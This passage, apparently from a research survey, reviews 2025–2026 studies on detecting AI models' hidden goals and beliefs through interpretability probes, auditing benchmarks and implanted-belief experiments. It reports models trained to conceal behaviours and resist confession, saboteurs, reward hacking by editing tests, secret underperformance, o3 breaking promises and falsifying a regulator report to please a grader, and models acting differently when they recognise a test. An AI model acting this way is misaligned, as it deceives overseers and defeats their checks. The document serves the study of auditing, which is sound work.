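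More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by extending the method, among other things to draw on several layers and positions at once. But they also found that the descriptions can become more useful for some auditing tasks early in training, then less useful as training continues.

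Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried instead to get models to report their own behaviour. They took hundreds of copies of a model, each trained to have a known behaviour, and trained one small add-on to the weights that made every copy describe its behaviour. They then attached the add-on to models that had not been used to train it. One was a replica of the reward-pleasing model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3. Across 100 questions, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it. It had not been directly trained to show one of the 16, which is some evidence of a goal behind the habits. However, it never reported trying to earn high scores.

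The add-on exposed many more habits but not the objective that connected them. The written descriptions helped auditors find that objective but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

### Success rates on fifty-six models

Results from a single model are limited evidence about auditing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours. They trained each behaviour into four models in different ways. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess it, using one of two methods. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

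| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator only chats with the model | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues many different pieces of raw text | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
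| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target continues replies that someone else began | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Honesty steering | Shifts activations towards honest answers | 22.3% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Best tool using activations | Reads or alters activations | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | Changes the weights so that the model describes its behaviour | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

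Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the best earlier tool, but AuditBench now lists one at 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. The best tools in the original study used a second AI to produce a wide variety of prompts, some of which drew revealing responses from the target. These tools did not examine the target's internals.

Reading or altering activations helped with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with one of these tools. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering was harmful overall, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

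In one case a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. The target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and when the investigator only chatted with it, it noticed this in just one of 16 attempts. Features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy, and it then succeeded in eight. But text completion with a helper model succeeded in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that cheated to pass tests. The features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

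Most of the 14 behaviours are dispositions, such as flattering users, growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, or inventing citations. A few sound more like goals. For example, one model is described as "secretly" wanting the user to become attached to it. Even in that case, the investigator only has to name the behaviour, not show that the model acts in order to create the attachment.

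Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. The pair correctly identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their goals, so the result is weak evidence of how well auditors would catch a model that hides them.

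### Planted goals and natural ones

Researchers plant goals so that they know what a search should find. They hope to eventually find unintended goals, which may be harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, whereas a goal that arises naturally could be more spread out.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a liking for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still found the quirk much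 more easily in some models than in others.

Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into one of the model's original training stages than when they added them afterwards. Blending them in is more like how an unintended preference would arise. Quirks were usually much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's replies. These results suggest that success rates on planted goals overstate how often the same methods would find unintended ones.

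But planting can also make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting often damages the model. In one published set, the models' conversational ability fell to 85.7% of the original's, and some gave only a yes or no when asked to explain themselves. The researchers also examined 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, which translates activations midway through the network into words. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

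These two findings point in opposite directions, so no simple correction can turn a success rate on planted goals into one for natural goals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether the benefits of a tool measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Even with better training, planted goals would still differ from natural ones because the auditor knows there is a goal to find and the person who planted it has already put it into words.

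### Fitting preferences to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that no one had planted. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

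Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers assumed that the value of each outcome fluctuates. Outcome x has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much the value fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the parrot has an average value of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If the two averages were equal, it would choose each half the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to the choices each model made and tested whether they predicted its other choices.

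The fit improved as models grew more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. These models also came closer to valuing a 50% chance of an outcome at half its value. When larger models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted value over 60% of the time.

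Some of the fitted preferences are disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference when asked directly. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's fitted value from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted values did, so the values can be decoded from the activations. But if a model's preferences mostly follow topics, a probe might predict them by recognising the topic.

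### Objections about wording and context

A model that tends to answer "A" whatever the options are will seem to have preferences it doesn't have. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question with the options in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always says "A" then chooses each outcome half the time and looks indifferent.

Swapping the order does not correct for differences in wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that models change their decisions when the same facts are worded to appeal to different values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which a model is deployed also reshapes its preferences, whereas the fitting method treats leftover inconsistency as random variation. If a purchasing agent prefers cheap chairs when the prompt mentions the budget and sturdy ones when it mentions staff health, its average preference does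 not describe what it prefers in either situation.

Another objection is that Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they would prefer instead of observing what they chose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research showing that models' stated preferences differ substantially from their choices, and that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

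*Utility Engineering* partly answers this objection. Larger models gave more consistent answers across variations of the same question, and the test with open questions went beyond choosing between "A" and "B". But at a rate of just over 60%, the fitted values leave many answers unexplained. The evidence suggests that large models have orderly preferences under one style of questioning. It does not settle whether those preferences are final, meaning that the model would pursue them in new situations.

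### A direction that tracks and changes choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, answered two of these objections. They had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They fitted a value to each task with Mazeika and colleagues' method and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the request. They then checked whether the probe detected preferences or only topics.

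On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on a separate network that encodes what a text is about but has no access to the model's preferences. This second probe did worse, so the first was probably using more than the topic.

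Better evidence came from keeping the tasks the same and changing the model's preferences. Gemma normally prefers benign tasks to harmful ones, and the probe scored the benign tasks higher. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher, but the probe on the separate network still scored the benign tasks higher. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, matching the change in the model's choices.

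The causal test also worked on Gemma. The researchers shifted the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other task the opposite way. The model chose the first task about 1% of the time at one extreme of the shift and about 99% at the other. Random directions of the same size had no effect. This evidence is at least as clear as the causal evidence for most truth probes. But the method produced no comparable effect on Qwen, where the probe had predicted choices even better. As with truth probes, a preference probe that predicts well does not guarantee control over the model's behavior.

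The same direction also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. So a probe trained to detect what a model prefers was also detecting what it takes to be true, perhaps because a model that prefers to be accurate represents true statements as better things to say. Someone using such a probe on a purchasing agent could mistake the agent's confidence in a supplier's claims for a preference for that supplier.

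Gilg and colleagues found a preference that guides the model's choices, but it belonged to whichever character the model was playing. A probe trained on the normal assistant predicted an evil character's preferences to some extent (correlation 0.24), even though the two characters' own preferences had a correlation of −0.15. The two characters therefore share some internal machinery. The researchers found no sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the characters, and the probe was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version of Qwen trained to be a sadist.

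One could say that the character, not the network, is the agent whose preferences matter. The firm would then need to know which character will handle its next order. In the Bird Labs experiment, changing the customer's subscription was enough to bring out a different character.

### Directions for character traits

Researchers have looked for dispositions more directly using persona vectors, a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. An automated procedure collects activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v. Marks and Tegmark found their truth direction in much the same way.

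Developers can monitor the trait by measuring how strongly new activations point along v. They can also change it by replacing the current list of activations, h, with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. This intervention provides the causal test of whether v influences the trait.

The method finds only traits that someone has thought to describe. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a search that started from the misbehaviour instead. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder and tested which features could push the original model towards such behaviour. The most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, activated strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that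 try to replace the assistant's usual character.

They interpret it as representing a type of character with several traits rather than a single trait. That would help explain how narrow training can have such broad effects. If training makes the model behave more like a villain in one task, the model may also adopt the villain's other habits.

Like the sycophancy feature that Chalmers discusses, persona vectors and features can help predict what an agent will do without showing whether it has a goal in doing so.

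### Plans in poems and puzzles

Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2025 that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. They asked it to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word for that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and their autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

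To see whether the model was using this plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations at the line break only. With a strong enough shift, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The shift worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, so the description had captured only part of the plan.

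Plans also appear in networks that have never learned language. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in planning method. They trained probes for concepts relevant to planning, watched plans form in the agent's activations, and then altered those plans to confirm that the plans affected the agent's actions.

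The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at once and explores several routes in parallel. The plans emerged in training together with an ability to play better when given extra time to compute, as one would expect if the agent used that time to plan.

In both cases the researcher knows the goal, which is to make the poem rhyme or to get the boxes onto their squares. Like Sen Sharma and colleagues' readings of a coding model's next task, these experiments show how the system will pursue a goal set by the prompt or the rules of the game.

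### Whether goal reading is catching up

Reading goals from a model's internals looks more promising than it did in early 2025, when Chalmers saw no obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. Researchers now get labels for preference probes from a model's own choices, and natural language autoencoders need no labels. In Gemma, shifting activations along a single direction almost completely determined which task the model chose. These results show that methods for reading beliefs can also work on at least some of a model's preferences.

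Some of the tools also work better on larger models. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on correctly described behaviours held out from its training 37.7% of the time in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% in one with 14 billion. If this trend continues, more capable agents could become easier to question with such tools. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on two models trained to underperform secretly, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. It described secret underperformance in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for comparable models not underperforming.

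Researchers have made the most progress in reading plans, because they can compare what they read with what the agent does next. Dispositions come second, at least when someone can describe the trait in advance. The firm needs little help reading the instructed goal, since it is already in the prompt. Final preferences are the hardest to read, and they are what the firm most needs to know in order to trust the agent with a new kind of task.

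Labels taken from choices cover only the choices researchers have offered. If the purchasing agent would favour a supplier only when drafting a long-term contract, and nobody has tested it on contracts, a probe could predict all its recorded choices without revealing the favouritism. A tool that makes the model describe itself might still find the favouritism, but these tools work best on behaviours that researchers have recently added. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on correctly described two behaviours 22% to 26% of the time when they were new to the model, but only 8% to 10% of the time when they had been there from the start, as a preference from the agent's original training would be.

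## Experiments that measure beliefs and goals in the same agent

The truth probes and the searches for preferences used different models and tasks, so their success rates are hard to compare. A few researchers have since looked for beliefs and goals in the same agent. In two studies, they put a language model in a small maze in which they knew where everything was and which move was best. In a third, they changed what a model believed and observed whose wishes it then followed.

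### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, found its way through grids drawn in text. The agent could see the whole grid, including the walls and a square marked as the goal. At each step it reasoned in writing and then moved up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes.

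The agent chose the best move less often on bigger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how often it chose the best move. This is what one would expect if the agent were heading for the goal square rather than following a habit such as keeping to the right.

The researchers then added a key. In some grids a locked door blocked the route, and the agent had to fetch the key first. It succeeded every time. In others they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. It rarely made a bad move on these grids, but 75% of its bad moves were towards the key.

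A third set of grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often on these grids (71.4%) than on identical grids without a key (75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the agent had an instructed goal and a disposition that sometimes conflicted with it. The researchers found this disposition from the agent's behavior, without looking at its activations.

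### Finding the goal square

The researchers used probes to find out what the agent represented about the grid. Each probe took the activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what was in that cell. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a more complex probe 75.7%, though the more complex probe may have computed part of the answer itself rather than reading it from the activations.

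The complex probe labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares correctly, depending on the size of the grid, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids. The probe located the agent about as well.

The position of the goal square is a fact about the world that the prompt states, so decoding it is not the same as reading the agent's goal. An agent told to avoid the square would also need to know where it was, and a probe could presumably find the position just as well. The evidence that the agent wanted to reach the square came from its behaviour.

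The researchers could also read some of the agent's plan. After the agent had finished reasoning, a decoder predicted its next move with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. The decoder was much worse at predicting longer plans. Using activations from before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would almost never get all five right. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read but later moves harder.

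Reading the agent's beliefs can help explain its mistakes. If the agent thinks the goal is two squares to the left of where it really is, a move that looks aimless may be a sensible attempt to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

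That suggests many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal, but the evidence is moderate. On open grids several moves can be equally good, so some bad moves will look good on an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. When the researchers altered activations one layer at a time, at the positions their probes had read, the agent's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. So it isn't clear that the agent used the map the probes recovered to choose its moves.

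### Splitting a bad decision in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the agent's values as well as its beliefs. The team included several researchers from the earlier study and used the same model, this time on one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They recorded 3,194 decisions.

For beliefs, they trained probes to recover the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They knew the right answers. For values there were no right answers to look up, so they worked backwards from the agent's own moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They gave each state of the grid a score, g, calculated from the model's activations in that state, and assumed that the agent tends to move to states with higher scores:

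P(move a) = exp[g(state after a)] / sum of exp[g(state after b)] over all four moves b

The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the moves the agent actually made come out as likely as possible.

Researchers who can read both an agent's beliefs and its values can ask what went wrong in a decision. Suppose a purchasing agent is 80% sure that supplier A's chairs are sturdy. It values an order from A at 10 if the chairs are sturdy and 0 if they aren't, and an order from supplier B at 6 either way. The agent orders from B, even though an order from A has a higher expected value of 8.

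Had the agent known the truth before ordering, it would have chosen A when the chairs were sturdy and B when they weren't, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Without knowing, its best choice was A, with an expected value of 8. It chose B and got 6. Its expected regret is therefore 9.2 − 6 = 3.2, which has two parts:

belief-action gap = 8 − 6 = 2

value of information = 9.2 − 8 = 1.2

The belief-action gap is what the agent lost by not doing what was best given its own beliefs. The value of information is what it lost by being unsure. In general, if v(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and E is an average over the states the agent thinks possible, weighted by how likely it thinks they are, then

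belief-action gap = maxₐ E[v(s, a)] − E[v(s, chosen action)]

value of information = E[maxₐ v(s, a)] − maxₐ E[v(s, a)]

The two always add up to the expected regret.

Beliefs alone are not enough to calculate either part. Suppose the agent secretly favours supplier B, so that ordering from B is worth 9 to it instead of 6. Its beliefs about the chairs haven't changed, but B is now its best choice and the belief-action gap is zero. A firm that assumed the agent shared its values would wrongly conclude that the agent had chosen B through carelessness.

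### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

Okcu and colleagues tested their probes and their value model on states they had held out from training.

| What they predicted | Possible answers | Source of the right answer | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent holds the key | 2 | The grid | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 2 | The grid | 100% | 88.6% |
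| The agent's exact location | 39 | The grid | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's next move, from its inferred values | 4 | The agent's choice | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Comparing the 100% for the key with the 29.2% for the move doesn't show that beliefs are over three times as easy to read as values, because the odds of guessing correctly differ. A random guess has a one-in-two chance of being right about the key, one in four about the next move, and one in 39 about the location. The prompt also told the agent whether it had the key, so the probe only had to recover something the model had just read. The location scores are low but far above chance, and before the agent reasoned, the probe's best guess was within one step of the true location 95.5% of the time.

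A deeper problem is that the first three rows measure how well a probe recovers a known fact, while the last row measures how well the inferred values predict behaviour. Nobody knows the agent's true values. The model also chose its moves with some randomness, so even its true values would not predict every move.

A control experiment on a different grid helps explain the low score. When the researchers fitted the value model to the agent's own moves, it predicted 45.4% of them. When they fitted it to the moves of a program that always takes the shortest path, using the same activations, it predicted 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves well, but the agent's own choices don't follow any such ranking very closely. A value model can score badly because values are hard to read or because the agent doesn't have stable ones.

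### Knowing the way is blocked and going anyway

On average, the belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the probes recovered the agent's position less accurately after reasoning. So the agent's moves became more consistent with its inferred values even though its decoded beliefs became vaguer. The gap also fell on states that were not used to train the probes. However, the researchers fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, and the before-reasoning model predicted moves little better than guessing, so some of the drop in the gap may come from the models and not from the agent.

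Other results from the same study are stronger evidence that the agent's beliefs and actions can diverge. In three cases where the agent tried to walk into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In a smaller set of decisions, they also asked it six questions about its surroundings as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed at 682 points, but at only 14 of those did any of the six answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

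Okcu and colleagues found that the agent's answers still helped somewhat to predict mistakes. Adding them to a forecast of whether a good choice was about to turn bad raised the forecast's score from 0.273 to 0.334, where random guessing scores 0.066. But most changes of mind happened with the agent's stated beliefs intact.

They then tried to control the agent's choice by changing its activations over up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning, where a probe could measure fairly well how decided the agent was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move made the agent choose that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from another decision worked better, but produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases.

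Changing the written reasoning affected this agent's choices far more than changing the activations the researchers tested. Even when the agent had been at least 95% sure of its original move, it switched 62.5% of the time after the researchers added one sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. In Gemma, by contrast, Gilg and colleagues found that one direction was enough to decide which task the model chose. This difference is a reason not to generalise from either model.

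### Changing a belief to expose a goal

Both maze studies had to estimate what the agent believed and then infer what it wanted. Researchers can learn more about an agent's goals if they change its beliefs themselves, as psychologists do when they move the water in a rat's maze.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied the idea to a problem in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever an automated grader scores highly. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

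*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, gives an example in which a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer for-loops, a longer way of doing the same thing. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how an AI behaves, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.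 Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

If a model writes comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that served its users would have a negative gap.

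The researchers first tried giving the model a belief about only one party, but this didn't work. One of their test models had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that European Union law favours comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and started writing comprehensions. The model's goal hadn't changed, but it had drawn a new conclusion about how to achieve that goal. Setting two parties against each other rules out this explanation.

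### Whom the models served

Before using the method on o3, Højmark and colleagues tried it on three versions of a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, as the original model already favoured the grader.

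They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The model based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood independently had the impression that the second model had learned the cheating behaviour less thoroughly.

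The main experiment covered four stages of an o3 training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some of the other tasks.

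Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
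|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did afterwards, so most of the effect came from the other copy, which became honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that copy's behaviour would have had good reason to think the model valued keeping its word. The pattern also appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators.

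This is some of the best evidence so far that researchers can learn about a goal that nobody planted. The evidence came from the agent's behaviour, but researchers had to control the agent's beliefs to get it.

### What the method leaves open

The experiment can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to avoid modification or to gain influence it can use later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The first motive would be a final preference and the second a plan that serves some other preference, and they could lead to very different behaviour once no grader is present.

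The method also compares only the parties the researchers thought to include. A firm could in principle train two copies of its purchasing agent. The first would believe that the firm wants sturdy chairs and that a certain supplier earns more from cheap ones, and the second would believe the reverse. This could reveal loyalty to that supplier, but only if the firm already suspected it and was able to train the model. A result of zero wouldn't rule out such loyalty, because the researchers had to refine their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

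Another difficulty is that a model's goals can affect which beliefs it reports. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership recalled the leadership's coding preferences almost perfectly, but it answered correctly only 27% of the time when asked about the preferences in European Union law. A copy trained only on the documents about the law answered correctly every time, so the documents were not hard to learn. The researchers found that in 18% of the first model's answers about the law, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one the leadership would have liked.

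The same imbalance complicates the o3 results. In its written reasoning, o3 hardly ever mentioned anyone's preferences other than the grader's. The late version may have sided with the grader partly because it recalled the grader's wishes and not the users'. The gap still grew when the researchers looked only at responses that correctly recalled an authority's preference. But this check required only that the model mention one of the two parties, so it doesn't show that the model weighed both and chose the grader. The model did so in at least one transcript, selected by the researchers, in which the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure and then broke its promise anyway.

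The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt. The model's behaviour still shifted towards the grader, but the shift did not grow during training. Models sometimes recognised the stated conflict as a test and picked the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. Training on documents avoids giving models that clue, provided they believe the documents.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

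Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models really believe facts implanted this way. They taught Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model used each claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim the way they represent true statements.

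Training on documents did well on the first two tests. A model that had learned the wrong baking temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven, and the error also influenced its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The model usually maintained the claim when a second AI spent four turns pointing out contradictions, or when the researchers said they had just trained it on something false. A persuasive prompt stating the claim also got the model to use it, but the model often gave it up when challenged.

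The results were worse for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

For the third test, the researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classified these claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that the model had only read in a prompt, which the model would often abandon under questioning. A truth probe can detect that a model represents a claim as true, but it doesn't measure how firmly the model holds that claim. A firm that relied on such a probe could mistake something its agent had just read on a supplier's website for a settled belief.

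Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, using a smaller model. It detected most of the falsehoods, except the most plausible ones, which were about recent events that could easily have happened. The model may still have believed the others, because the probe may have detected the style of the invented documents, which contain more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text. Still, a sufficiently capable model might learn to use the same signs to work out which of its beliefs someone had planted.

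In the o3 experiment, the model might have suspected that the information was fake, since it is odd to claim that OpenAI's leadership has firm views on quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs that a model had such suspicions, and found one. They acknowledge that a model could have doubts without writing them down, and that the method may stop working on more capable models.

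Making a new model for every belief is also slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, each paired with a tag stating the fact. They tested the model on facts it hadn't seen, counting an answer as a success if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 86% after training on ten thousand facts.

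The resulting beliefs were less robust under challenge than those from training on a single fact. But models trained on one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones when researchers asked them about actual places, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and made-up names. The model trained with tags mostly kept this ability. The copies of o3 that revealed a preference for the grader had also been trained heavily on invented documents. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check what else that training had changed, so some of what they measured may be true only of the copies and not of o3 itself.

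## What investigators could tell about frontier models' beliefs and motives

In the experiments so far, researchers set the task and usually knew something about the right answer. When one of the most advanced ("frontier") models does something its developer didn't intend, investigators have to start from the record of what happened. They can question the model, read its written reasoning, replay the episode with changes and, if the developer lets them, examine the model's activations. Investigators have learned a fair amount this way about what the models believed, but less about why they acted as they did.

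### The belief that this is a test

A firm might test a purchasing agent on a made-up order before trusting it with a real one. If the agent recognises the test, its good conduct shows only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. Researchers call recognising a test in this way "evaluation awareness".

Anthropic discusses its models' beliefs and motives in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was far better than earlier models at knowing when it was being tested. Anthropic also considered it its most aligned model so far, but its researchers struggled to tell whether the model was well-intentioned or performing for an evaluator. They decided that the behaviour wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when they think someone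 cares. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the model's motive, and showing that the model recognises tests doesn't establish its motive.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched the activations of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for unspoken awareness of being tested, and studied whether suppressing that awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model misbehaves more once researchers suppress the belief, some of its good conduct depended on thinking it was being tested. But such interventions can have side effects. Honesty steering, for example, made some of the AuditBench models admit to faults they didn't have.

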